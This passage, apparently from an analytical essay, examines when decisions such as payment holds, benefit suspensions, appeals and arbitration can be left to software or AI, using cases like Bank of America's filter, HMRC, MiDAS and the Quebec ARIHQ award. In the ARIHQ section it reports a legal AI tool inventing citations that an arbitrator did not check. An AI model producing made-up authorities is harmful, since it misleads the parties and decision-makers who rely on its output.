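If a wrong hold costs $100, the loose setting passes the $160 test, but the bank would still do better with the strict one. The loose setting's extra holds prevent $200,000 of fraud but do almost $400,000 of harm. A bank should therefore test each loosening of the threshold separately.

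Some victims also insist on paying. If a quarter of the 800 persuade the bank to release the money, or send it through another bank, the holds stop 600 frauds and the break-even cost falls to $120. Respondents to the FCA's consultation raised this problem, and the FCA confirmed in its final guidance that a bank may use the delay to try to talk the customer out of paying.

With these error rates, holding a payment is worthwhile only if a wrong hold costs less than about 16% of the payment, which is $8 on a $50 purchase and $1,600 on a $10,000 transfer. This favours letting the AI hold large payments, whereas a cap on the amount would let it hold only small ones. But a large transfer may be the deposit on a house, and a two-day delay could cause the sale to collapse.

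Banks don't bear most of the cost of wrong holds. Under the UK rules, a bank owes the customer for interest and charges that result directly from the delay, but the FCA excludes wider losses, such as a missed investment. UK banks must also reimburse many victims of this kind of fraud. If a fraud costs the bank $1,000 and a wrong hold costs it $5, it will accept up to 200 wrong holds for every fraud it stops. If the true cost of a wrong hold is $50, only 20 are justified. The FCA expects banks to record how long each delay lasts and whether they eventually complete the payment, so they should know *t*, even if they don't know *d* or *r*.

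### Bank of America's fraud filter

In 2020, Bank of America ran prepaid debit cards that carried unemployment benefits for 12 US states. Complaints about unauthorised transactions surged that summer. Staff had been able to investigate these by checking where a transaction took place, looking at cash machine footage or contacting the cardholder. On 28 September the bank introduced an automated filter with three indicators. If a complaint met any of them, the bank automatically rejected it and generally froze the account, according to the bank's agreement with the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator (*Consent Order*, 2022).

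People who had reported a theft could then lose access to the rest of their benefits, and a frozen account could not accept new payments. The CFPB found that the filter had wrongly rejected about 188,000 complaints. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The bank could lift a freeze, but until March 2021 it generally required Californians to prove their identity to the state's employment agency first. In July 2020 that agency had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it answered and resolved only 1% of calls. The bank had not told the agency about the filter. The bank's rejection letters to Californians did not mention the freeze, and some cardholders received no notice of it.

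Cardholders nationwide went weeks and sometimes months without their benefits. Some missed bills or faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car. Even at $10 a day, the cost of a wrong freeze reaches the $160 limit from the earlier example after 16 days, not including the cost of losing a home.

In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of each account, which it called "unmanageable" at that volume. It used the filter instead of the investigation that could have given the freeze some option value. The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 Californian complaints that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

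Criminals were stealing pandemic benefits, so the bank had good reason to act quickly, but a less harmful design was available. In March 2021 it began to block cards instead of freezing accounts. These blocks were easier to reverse because customers could lift them by proving their identity directly to the bank. The bank kept using the same filter to reject complaints until June.

The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* describes the filter as a simple set of flags with a low bar for freezing benefits. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and RegReport's *Actions BofA must take over botching of unemployment benefits card program detailed* (2022) reports the other $125 million, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The CFPB also ordered the bank to compensate people for the disputed transactions and for the financial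 harm they suffered while locked out. People who could prove larger losses could ask an independent administrator for more.

A regulator no longer lets the bank freeze an unemployment benefit card solely because of an automated fraud filter, even though a freeze is supposedly reversible.

### Child benefit and travel records

The UK tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for thousands of families in 2025 because travel records suggested they had left the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports HMRC's statement that staff made each suspension. If so, the decision was not fully delegated to AI. The case is still useful for judging whether a suspension is reversible, because a family loses the same income whether staff or an AI stops the payments.

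In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed claimants who still seemed to be working in the UK. HMRC then suspended 3,656 claims and found 61% of them ineligible. It treated this rate as a reason to suspend payments immediately. But when it expanded the exercise in August 2025, it had to use temporary staff and dropped the payroll check because it was too complicated for them. The data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only later.

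The records covered booked flights, whether or not people travelled, but not ferries or trains. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a family who booked a trip to Portugal in 2023, cancelled it because of a serious illness and received a letter from HMRC two years later. People who flew from Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic also appeared not to have returned. Of 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, 744 were eligible. This was a correlated error, and a person looking only at the travel data would have made the same mistake.

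By October 2025, HMRC had suspended 23,794 claims. Its chief executive, Marks (2026), told MPs in a letter that about 14,400 of these claimants were eligible and 9,300 were not. Both numbers are uncertain. HMRC let some people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who should have lost the benefit. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported in January that 5,600 cases were still open because people had not replied, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. HMRC may therefore have counted a large share of the 9,300 as ineligible because they did not reply.

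HMRC restored payments to eligible families and backdated them. It finished 76% of these cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, but could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. Travellers to most European countries had to complete a 14-page form with more than 70 questions. HMRC paid £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people, and cited this as a sign that the harm was limited. But the total covers only people who applied and could show financial loss or distress, so it is probably a poor measure of the harm.

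HMRC estimates that the exercise saved £60 million, or more than £4,000 for each eligible family it suspended. HMRC could have kept nearly all of that saving by writing to people first. If each of the 9,300 ineligible families received £45 a week, roughly the current rate for two children, paying them for another four weeks would have cost about £1.7 million, or less than £120 for each family wrongly suspended. HMRC could also have tried to recover some of that money.

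The case for holding a payment is much weaker for a regular benefit than for a bank transfer. A fraudster may take the whole sum of a transfer at once, whereas stopping a benefit a month late loses only a month's benefit. Continuing to pay while asking questions is therefore the more reversible choice for HMRC.

HMRC changed to this approach in March 2026. It now gives claimants at least a month to respond before suspending payments, and it has restored the initial payroll check. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so cases to close were ineligible. HMRC can evidently find ineligible claims without suspending everyone's payments first.

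### Whether a hearing must come first

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City ended people's welfare payments and gave them a full hearing only afterwards. The court ruled that the constitutional right to due process required a hearing first, because an eligible person could lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting. The hearing could be fairly simple, but recipients needed notice of the reasons, a chance to speak and question witnesses, and an impartial person to decide.

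Justice Hugo Black pointed out in dissent that payments to ineligible people could be irreversible too, because the government would seldom recover money from people too poor to repay it. He expected officials to respond by investigating new applicants for longer, which would leave eligible people with nothing in the meantime. The objection is serious because the government has a reason to make benefits harder to get if it can't easily stop them later.

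Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court let the government stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed how much the benefit mattered to the person, how likely a mistake was and how much an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and what the hearing would cost the government. This test resembles the break-even rule, except that the cost of a prior hearing includes the benefits paid to ineligible people while they wait for it.

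The court distinguished disability benefits from welfare because eligibility for disability benefits didn't depend on financial need. The decisions also relied largely on medical reports, and anyone who won would receive back pay. But more than a year could pass between the last payment and the final decision. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that the Eldridge family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and had to sleep in one bed. Back pay would cover the missed benefits but would not return the house. The majority gave too much weight to back pay compared with what the family could lose while waiting for it.

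Due process generally restrains governments, not private banks running fraud checks, but the court's balancing test can still help a deployer decide when to ask questions before it acts. There is no time for a hearing before a ten-second transfer, and a delay of a few hours usually does little harm. When a block would cut off someone's main income for weeks, notice and a chance to reply should come first unless the money would otherwise disappear. Software has also made this process cheaper than it was in 1976. Sending 23,794 letters one month before suspending payments costs very little more than sending them on the day of the suspension.

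### Reversibility as a limit on AI agents

Designers of AI agents also use reversibility to decide how much an agent may do alone. Tomašev and colleagues propose stricter controls for irreversible tasks, such as executing a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider. They count drafting an email and flagging a database entry as reversible. But whether a flag is reversible depends on how other software and staff respond to it, which the agent's designer may not know. Flags in Bank of America's system, for example, cut people off from their benefits.

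*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a design for large organisations, including banks, in which every act that software performs alone must be authorised, audited and reversible. The design also uses thresholds based on risk level and amount to decide when to escalate to a person, but Goujon leaves their values for later work. The design is conceptual, and Goujon presents no results from using it.

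Taken literally, the reversibility requirement would prevent a bank's software from releasing instant payments. In the earlier example, the bank releases 994,205 payments without a hold, 200 of them fraudulent, and can't count on recovering any. It can't have a person approve each one. A rule that considers both reversibility and amount is more practical, because software can then release small irreversible payments while people examine the large ones.

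However, an account's balance is a poor guide to whether software should be allowed to freeze it. A $200 account falls below almost any threshold, but it may hold all the money its owner has. A time limit would protect the owner better. The bank could let software place a hold that ends after 24 hours unless a person examines the case and extends it. If a wrong hold costs $30 a day and leaves $20 of lasting harm, a one-day hold costs $50, at which point the loose setting in the table breaks even with the strict one. A fraudster could wait for the hold to end, so the bank would need enough staff to examine the most suspicious cases within the day.

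## Availability of appeal as a reason to automate

A bank can make a hold expire after a day, but a wrong refusal normally stands until the affected person challenges it. Supporters of automation often treat the right to appeal to a person as a reason to let software decide first. Staff can then concentrate on the disputed cases, which are far fewer than the undisputed ones. This argument depends on wronged people appealing, and often very few people appeal.

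### Sir Geoffrey Vos's version

Sir Geoffrey Vos developed this argument in speeches he gave as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. His usual example is damages for personal injury. In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025), he suggested that claimants might prefer a figure from an AI to a two-year wait for a similar one from a judge, especially if they could still appeal to a judge. In *What a difference a year makes* (2025), he estimated that the AI would need a couple of minutes to produce a figure.

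Vos treats the final decisions of courts differently. If a government computer miscalculates a pension, the pensioner can ask a court to review it, but nobody can review a court's final decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), he predicted that routine cases would move to machines because of cost, at first only where the parties agreed, and that human judges would still make the final appellate decisions about people's basic rights. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), a lecture he gave in Sydney in August, he thought people would probably come to accept machines resolving small disputes at first instance. But he insisted on the parties' informed consent, and he asked, without answering, whether legislators should keep a final human appeal in every case.

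Vos thinks judicial decisions need human judges because they are "the end of the road", but he also raised the main objection to this view, that a trial judge's decision is not final if the loser can appeal. The more firmly the law guarantees an appeal to a human judge, the weaker this reason for having a human judge at trial becomes.

One reply is that the trial decision is usually final, because most losers don't appeal. Another is that appeal courts, as Vos remarked, do not overturn a decision merely because they would have reached a different conclusion on the facts. Suppose an AI finds that a claimant's back pain lasted six months, not two years, and awards £4,000. If the appeal judge defers to that finding, no person has decided how long the pain lasted. The argument works only if the claimant can get a fresh decision on the facts as well as the law.

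Deciding a case afresh on appeal is expensive. Suppose a human decision costs £2,000, whether made initially or on appeal, and a machine decision costs almost nothing. Letting the machine decide first saves an average of £1,800 a case if 10% of cases go to appeal, and £800 if 60% do. The saving comes entirely from cases in which nobody appeals, and the machine's mistakes in those cases go uncorrected.

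### How many mistakes an appeal corrects

Let *a* be the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and *r* the share of those who win. The share of wrongful refusals that still stands after appeals is

1 − *ar*

If a deployer wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 10% of them appeal (*a* = 10%) and 80% of those appeals succeed (*r* = 80%), then 80 refusals are corrected and 920 remain. Perfect reviewers would correct only 20 more, while doubling the number of wronged people who appeal would correct 80 more. Without better reviewers, 62.5% of the wronged people would have to appeal for half of the wrongful refusals to be corrected.

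Appeals at these rates also make little difference to the break-even rule. In the earlier example, the error rate was 5% for software and 3% for staff, and the limit was $2,000. If all the errors are wrongful refusals, appeals reduce the lasting error rate to 4.6% for software and 2.76% for staff, because people can appeal against both kinds of decision. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.84, so the limit rises only to about $2,170, even if hearing appeals costs nothing.

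The availability of appeal would be a stronger reason to automate if reviewers caught the machine's mistakes more often than their colleagues' mistakes. This is plausible because overruling software is less awkward than overruling a colleague, but reviewers may also defer to the machine.

Appeals rarely correct decisions that wrongly favour the claimant. Someone who receives $300 for food that never spoiled has no reason to complain, and the policyholders who share the cost don't know about it. An insurer that judges its system by how many appeals succeed can therefore improve its record by paying more of the doubtful claims. In a dispute between two parties, by contrast, the losing side usually has a reason to appeal.

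An insurer can also improve its record by refusing people who seldom appeal. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 500 people in each of two groups, and 20% of the first group appeal but only 5% of the second. If 80% of appeals succeed, the insurer records 80 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second. The system looks four times worse for the first group, although it made as many mistakes in the second and more of those remain uncorrected.

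Appeals are more useful for discovering errors that share a cause. If 1,000 wrongful refusals all have the same cause, one successful appeal could reveal it, and the deployer could reopen the other 999 without waiting for complaints. But the deployer has to be willing to act on what it learns. The department behind Robodebt kept averaging incomes after losing appeals.

The University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens* presents research by Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko and claims that digital administration turns individuals into quality controllers. This fairly describes what happens when a deployer relies on appeals to find its mistakes. The deployer saves money on checking by leaving it to unpaid people whom it may have wronged.

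### Overturn rates in US health insurance

The *overturn rate*, the share of appeals that succeed, is easy to mistake for the share of all decisions that are wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of those 1,000 claimants, 100 appeal and 80 win. Of the 9,000 claimants it correctly refused, 20 appeal and all lose. The overturn rate is 67%, but only 10% of the refusals were wrong. If 900 of the correctly refused claimants had appealed and lost, the overturn rate would have been 8% for the same refusals.

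The latest US figures come from two reports by the health policy organisation KFF. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for advance approval of care. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for care that patients had already received, under plans that individuals buy on the federal website HealthCare.gov. The last row of the table can be calculated from the others.

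| 2024 figures | Medicare Advantage | Marketplace plans, in-network claims |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial denials | 4.1 million | About 85 million |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% | About 0.3% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded at least partly | 80.7% | About 34% |
| Share of all denials reversed on appeal | About 9% | About 0.1% |

These figures combine decisions by people and by software, so they do not measure how well AI performs. An overturn rate is also little evidence about the decisions that nobody appealed. Even if every Medicare Advantage appeal reached the right result, anywhere from 9% to 98% of denials could have been wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. The share could also be below 9% because, as KFF points out, some of the original requests may have lacked a document that the patient or doctor supplied on appeal. In those cases, the insurer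 may have decided reasonably on the information it had.

Appeal rates and outcomes also vary widely between insurers. Patients appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS Health. Appeals succeeded 51% of the time at Kaiser and 95.5% at Centene. A high success rate could mean that an insurer makes many bad decisions, that it corrects them willingly, or that its patients appeal only when they have a strong case.

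The low appeal rate in marketplace plans is less alarming than it looks, because many patients may have had little to gain from an appeal. Insurers gave administrative reasons, such as duplicate claims or missing information, for a quarter of denials, and lack of medical necessity for only 5%. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, the patient is still waiting for treatment, and the doctor who requested it probably has a reason to help with an appeal.

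But some people don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 survey, only 34% of marketplace enrollees knew they had a right to appeal to someone outside the insurer, according to KFF. In 2024, patients sought external review of just 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld.

AI could make appealing much easier. KFF notes AI tools may help patients and doctors challenge denials, and Vos says people are already bringing more court cases because language models are widely available. If AI raised *a* from 10% to 50%, appeals would correct 400 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals instead of 80. People who were correctly refused would presumably appeal more often too, and the deployer would lose much of the saving that made automation attractive.

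### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reviewed its automated decisions whether or not anyone had appealed. Its MiDAS system accused people of benefit fraud from October 2013 to August 2015, often without anyone examining the case. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. It sometimes averaged a worker's earnings over three months, the same error as in Robodebt, which averaged over longer periods.

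The agency first reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone, and 93% were wrong. After it had reviewed all 40,195 such findings, the error rate was about 85%. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and about 44% of those were wrong. Unlike overturn rates, these error rates do not depend on who appealed.

Everyone accused had a right to appeal within 30 days, but many did not find out about the accusation in time. The agency sent questionnaires and notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, and mailed others to old addresses. The questionnaire asked people whether they had intentionally given false information. If they did not answer within 10 days, the system could treat their silence as grounds for a fraud finding. The notice that followed gave little detail about what the person had supposedly done.

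Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. By then, the deadline had passed, and they needed a good excuse to appeal late. The penalty was generally four times the alleged overpayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest.

When claimants sued, the state argued that they had also missed the deadline to sue. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2019, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022. Better reviewers would not have helped the people who never saw a notice, because *r* makes no difference in the formula when *a* is zero.

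### What an appeal needs

To correct mistakes, an appeal process needs:

- notice that actually reaches the person
- reasons specific enough to answer
- enough time to respond
- little or no cost
- suspended effect, meaning that the deployer does not enforce the decision while the appeal is pending
- an independent reviewer with the power to change the decision

MiDAS failed to give adequate notice and reasons, which made the 30-day limit much harsher than it sounds. Rules in Finland, California and the EU guarantee or encourage a human appeal after an automated decision, but they cover different parts of this list.

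### Finland's free request for rectification

Finland's Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003, as amended) lets public authorities automate a decision only if it needs no case-by-case judgement or an official has already supplied that judgement. The person affected must also have a free way to ask the authority to correct the decision, called a *request for rectification*. *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), the amendment that added these conditions, also forbids authorities from deciding such requests automatically. A Finnish administrative court had told Parliament that automated decision-making was clearly unsuitable for appeals (Hallinto-oikeus, 2022).

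The appeal condition does not apply when the system approves a claim that concerns no other party. This exception makes sense because nobody would appeal, but it also means the condition does not protect taxpayers from wrongful payments.

The rest of the Act covers most of the list. The authority must normally give reasons, explain how to request rectification and state that it decided the case automatically. People have 30 days from receiving the decision to make the request. If a binding decision starts this period, the authority must normally get a receipt for the letter, which would have helped many people in Michigan. It usually may not enforce a decision until the decision is final. It can also reopen a clearly mistaken decision on its own initiative within five years, so it can correct an error shared by many cases even for people who never complained.

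Whether an appeal is available can be a complicated question. The KEHA Centre, which supports Finland's employment services, uses fixed rules to issue automated statements about jobseekers, and whoever pays their unemployment benefit relies on those statements. According to KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), a jobseeker cannot appeal against the statement itself but can ask the employment authority to reconsider it. Otherwise, they must wait for the payer's decision, request a version they can appeal against, and then take that to an appeals board.

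The agency considers this enough to meet the legal condition. This reading is defensible, since the Act also accepts a request equivalent to rectification, but a confused jobseeker could easily give up partway through.

The first reviewer belongs to the same authority or a closely connected one, and the person affected can usually go to court afterwards. In Finnish social services, local boards have seldom changed decisions at this first stage, called rectification, and people have mostly had to go to court to get a mistake corrected.

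### California's human appeal exception

California's new privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, as National Law Review explains. A business can avoid them by involving a person enough in each decision. From January 2027, businesses that don't must generally let people opt out of automation in significant decisions, including those about loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. The final list omits insurance, which an earlier draft included.

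Under section 7221, which the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* covers, a business does not have to offer an opt-out if people can easily appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output and must consider any information the person provides.

Businesses will often find it cheaper to offer an appeal than to let people opt out of an automated decision. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants. If 5% opt out, its staff must decide 500 applications. If the software refuses 2,000 applicants and 10% of them appeal, staff review only 200. But if the lender offers only appeals, an applicant with an unusual work history, who might have opted out, can reach a person only after a refusal.

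### Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except most small ones, to let users complain when the platform removes their content or suspends their account. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely" by automated means. Users get this right whether software or a person made the first decision, so, unlike in Finland, the appeal is not a condition of automation. The Act therefore lets platforms fully automate the first decision but not the decision on a complaint.

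People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, which partly solves the problem of decisions that wrongly favour the poster. An insurer has no obvious equivalent, since outsiders rarely know that it has paid a false claim.

The words "not solely" leave it unclear whether a platform could lawfully have software assess every complaint while one employee supervises thousands of outcomes. The answer would depend on how much supervision the Act requires, whereas California's exception clearly calls for a person to review each appeal.

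| What an appeal needs | Finland | California | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | With the decision; must disclose automation | Before the business uses the system | With the decision; must disclose automation |
| Reasons | Required, with exceptions | On request | Required |
| Time to appeal | 30 days | No minimum in the exception | At least six months |
| Low cost | Free | Easy, with minimal steps | Free |
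| Suspended effect | Usually | Not required | Not required |
| Reviewer | An official, usually at the same authority; then often a court | A person with power to change the decision, who may work for the business | Platform staff supervise; users can then go to an outside body, whose decision is not binding |

Finland does best on this list, mainly because an appeal there usually suspends the decision. Suspension would have stopped Michigan from taking people's wages while they appealed. But suspending a refusal does not pay the benefit or approve the loan, so an applicant needs a quick answer or an interim payment instead. California gives businesses 45 days to respond to an appeal and lets them extend this to 90, by which time someone else will probably have rented the flat that an automated system refused the applicant.

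All three rules allow the deployer's own staff to hear the first appeal. This is not always a serious weakness, since Medicare Advantage insurers reversed four in five of their own denials when patients appealed. An independent reviewer matters more when the mistake is in a rule that the deployer wants to keep. An employee may correct a misread invoice but hesitate to say that the method of calculating debts is unlawful.

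Finland and the EU also make no exception for appeals that software would grant. eBay automatically approved buyers' first appeals against strikes, which spared buyers a wait and freed staff for harder appeals. A Finnish authority could not automatically grant a request for rectification, even if its software had recognised an obvious mistake. It would be better to let software grant appeals but only people reject them, with a cap on the sum software can grant so that appealing does not become an easy way to get a false claim paid.

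## Consent and legal limits on full automation

People can appeal an automated decision after they receive it. If the deployer asks for their consent, they can also refuse automation beforehand, and some laws prohibit it to protect them. Neither consent nor legal prohibition depends on the system's error rate. For example, two companies may agree to let a mediocre system settle their dispute. EU law bars even an excellent system from closing a delivery rider's account on its own.

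### When consent is worth something

Consent is most meaningful after a dispute has arisen, because each side then knows the amount at stake, the evidence and the cost of the alternative. Suppose a supplier claims $10,000 from a customer. A human arbitrator would cost each side $3,000 and an AI $300. The supplier has a 70% chance of winning with the human and 62% with the AI. After costs, the supplier can expect to receive $4,000 with the human and $5,900 with the AI, while the customer can expect to lose $10,000 with the human and $6,500 with the AI. Both should therefore choose the AI, even if it makes more mistakes.

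In effect, the parties have applied the break-even rule themselves, and they bear both the errors and the cost of review. Each saves $2,700, so both should agree unless the AI shifts the expected award against one of them by more than that. But a customer short of cash may prefer a slow process and can refuse. Any opt-in that needs both parties' consent has this weakness, including the AAA's.

A clause in a negotiated contract avoids the problem, because the companies agree to it before either knows which of them will bring a claim. In *AI in Arbitration* (2026), Vos sees little to worry about in such clauses. He thinks companies should be as free to choose an AI arbitrator as they are to choose which country's law applies, and he expects many to choose one because it is cheaper. However, a clause signed in 2026 might govern a dispute in 2031, after the vendor has replaced the model several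 times. The companies could limit the clause to small disputes over documents and let either side withdraw if the system changes.

Consent to a standard consumer term means much less. The company writes the term, chooses the provider and may send that provider thousands of disputes, while the customer accepts the term with all the others when buying a phone. Shopping around may not help, because arbitration clauses are so common. Sandy, in *California's S.B. 82 Narrows Reach of Consumer Arbitration Agreements*, cites studies that found them in more than 90% of certain consumer contracts. Companies also try to enforce these clauses in disputes that nobody could have foreseen when the customer agreed, according to Horton, in *Accidental Arbitration*.

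Ware (2025), in *Repeal the FAA's "Arising Out Of" Requirement*, lists other problems with these arbitration clauses, including bans on class actions and courts' reluctance to correct arbitrators' legal mistakes. Both would matter more if an AI decided the cases. If it misread the same refund term in 10,000 cases, each customer would have to discover the mistake alone, and even then a court might not correct it. Bloomberg Government reports that the American Arbitration Association expects its AI Arbitrator to handle consumer and employment disputes eventually, so these problems may soon arise in practice.

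The best defence of a consumer contract term that sends disputes to an AI is that a human hearing over a $90 purchase costs more than the purchase, so the customer would otherwise have no practical way to resolve the dispute. But the company can offer this benefit without the customer's advance consent. It could bind only itself, by promising to accept the AI's decision, and let the customer choose whether to use the AI once a dispute arises.

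People consent more readily to an AI decision when the alternative is slow or expensive, which makes their consent harder to interpret. If an insurer offers a machine's decision today or a person's in six months, nearly everyone will choose the machine, including people who think it is worse. They are still better off having the choice, but the insurer controls its own queue and could lengthen it by cutting staff. The campaign group Oakland Privacy similarly argued, in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), that litigants' consent to putting their personal data into public AI systems hardly matters, because a lawsuit already places them under some coercion. An insurer that wants to rely on consent should offer a human decision within days and see how many people still choose the machine.

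### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* because he had delegated his authority to AI. The parties had agreed to a human arbitrator. This is the first publicly reported case of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*.

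The dispute began with Osman, a company that provides residential care for adults. It signed two agreements with a public health authority in August 2019, but the first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman wanted about C$1,225,000 for the period in between. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. A national agreement negotiated by Osman's trade association, ARIHQ, gave providers 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement, but ARIHQ did not send the notice until 1 August 2024. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

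The arbitrator relied only on an article by a legal scholar, three court judgments and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article, and the reference numbers of the judgments led to unrelated cases. The award did not exist. The nearest match was a labour tribunal's decision about a statutory deadline, while the arbitrator had cited the award on a contractual one.

The court refused to set the award aside for legal error, because Quebec judges may not review the merits of an arbitrator's decision and the province's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement. Judges may, however, set an award aside if the arbitrator seriously departed from the agreed procedure. Justice Martin Sheehan held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision and reasons. He explained that writing reasons matters partly because people often discover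 as they write that their first impression was wrong. He inferred from the citations, without expert evidence, that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result.

The arbitrator gave *Global Arbitration Review* a different account, which Mayer Brown quotes. He said he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and did not check them. If so, "delegation" overstates what happened, because the AI decided nothing. Invented citations are good evidence that nobody checked the output, but they don't reliably show who reached the conclusion. The court's order is easier to defend than its finding, because on either account the parties did not get reasons that the arbitrator had checked against real cases.

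The judgment allows considerable use of AI. Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable tool, and compared acceptable help from AI to the help given by research assistants, clerks and translators. An award with some false references might still stand if the AI played a minimal part or the references concerned a minor issue. He did not decide what should happen on an appeal or judicial review, where a court might uphold a sound decision despite a faulty procedure.

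The case did not involve parties who had agreed to let AI decide. If they had, the main ground for setting the award aside would be weaker, because the procedure would match their agreement. But Sheehan also relied on public confidence and the secrecy of deliberations, which the parties may not be able to waive.

He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator, who could dismiss the claim for the same reason. A deployer that counted only wrong outcomes might find no error in this case.

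### Machine-made awards under US law

The winner of a US arbitration can ask a court to confirm the award, which turns it into a judgment that the state will enforce. Without confirmation, the winner may have only a contractual promise to sue on. Scholars disagree about whether the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) of 1925 allows courts to confirm an award that no human made.

Szalai (2025), in *Stranger Disputes*, argues that the Federal Arbitration Act covers arbitration by AI. The Act does not define arbitration, and the merchants who lobbied for it wanted a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. If two companies knowingly choose an AI arbitrator, enforcing its award serves that purpose. But Szalai thinks AI arbitrators are unsuitable for consumer and workplace disputes.

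Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, gives three main arguments against confirmation:

- In 1925 an "arbitrator" was a human being, and courts give words in a statute the meaning they had when it was passed.
- Courts can set an award aside for corruption, partiality or misconduct, and these grounds make little sense for software.
- In *Hall Street v. Mattel*, the Supreme Court held that parties can't add grounds for review by contract, so they shouldn't be able to redefine "arbitrator" by contract either.

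Evans accepts that an agreement to use AI may bind the parties as a contract, just as an agreement to flip a coin might, but in his view neither method produces an award.

The second argument seems the strongest, because confirming awards without a workable check would be dangerous. The third goes beyond the text of the Act, which lists the grounds for review but doesn't define "arbitrator". Courts often apply old words to new inventions, which weakens the first argument. Evans replies that arbitrators must judge whether conduct was reasonable or in good faith, which he thinks software can only imitate. That reply has little force when the dispute is about whether a notice arrived within 90 days.

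Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, reads the Federal Arbitration Act as covering only decisions by a "person", which leaves each state free to allow or forbid AI arbitration. A California law enacted on 30 September 2026 bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). The law makes no exception for parties who agree to such delegation.

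In *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), Reed Smith concluded from a January draft of the bill that the AAA's AI Arbitrator could not be used in California arbitrations. Legislators later removed some of the broader prohibitions, including one on delegating any task that could influence a decision. But a court could well consider the AAA system's draft award part of the decision. The law may not apply to a service such as Arbitrus.ai, because it has no human arbitrator who could delegate the decision.

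Federal law could also override California's ban. Horton told Bloomberg that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration risks conflicting with the FAA unless the Supreme Court rules that the Act excludes automation. California's ban is therefore vulnerable if Szalai is right about the Act, but the state has more freedom to ban fully automated arbitration if Evans is right.

Mayer Brown notes that French law allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator, whereas Vos thinks parties in England can agree to use a machine. He considers it harder to say what happens when it goes wrong. The loser could try to challenge the award on grounds of public policy, but nobody knows how an English court would respond.

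This uncertainty can justify paying for an arbitrator who never changes a draft. Suppose the AI's drafts are as accurate as a person's, so a $2,000 review prevents no errors. If a court has a 10% chance of refusing to enforce a $50,000 award that no person made, the arbitrator's involvement is still worth up to $5,000 to the winner. But to get an enforceable award, the parties have to pay for a real review, not just a signature. Evans considers the review cosmetic if the arbitrator lacks the time, expertise or information to evaluate the draft, or works under pressure to accept it.

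### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European data protection law restricts full delegation far more widely. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so a deployer can break the rule even if nobody objects. Favourable decisions can also have legal effects, so Article 22 does not separate payments from refusals, although many insurers do.

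The exceptions allow a deployer to fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

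"Necessary" is a strict standard. An insurer may struggle to meet it, however accurate its software, if staff could decide the claims at reasonable cost. Consent must also be freely given, so the problem of the six-month queue applies here too.

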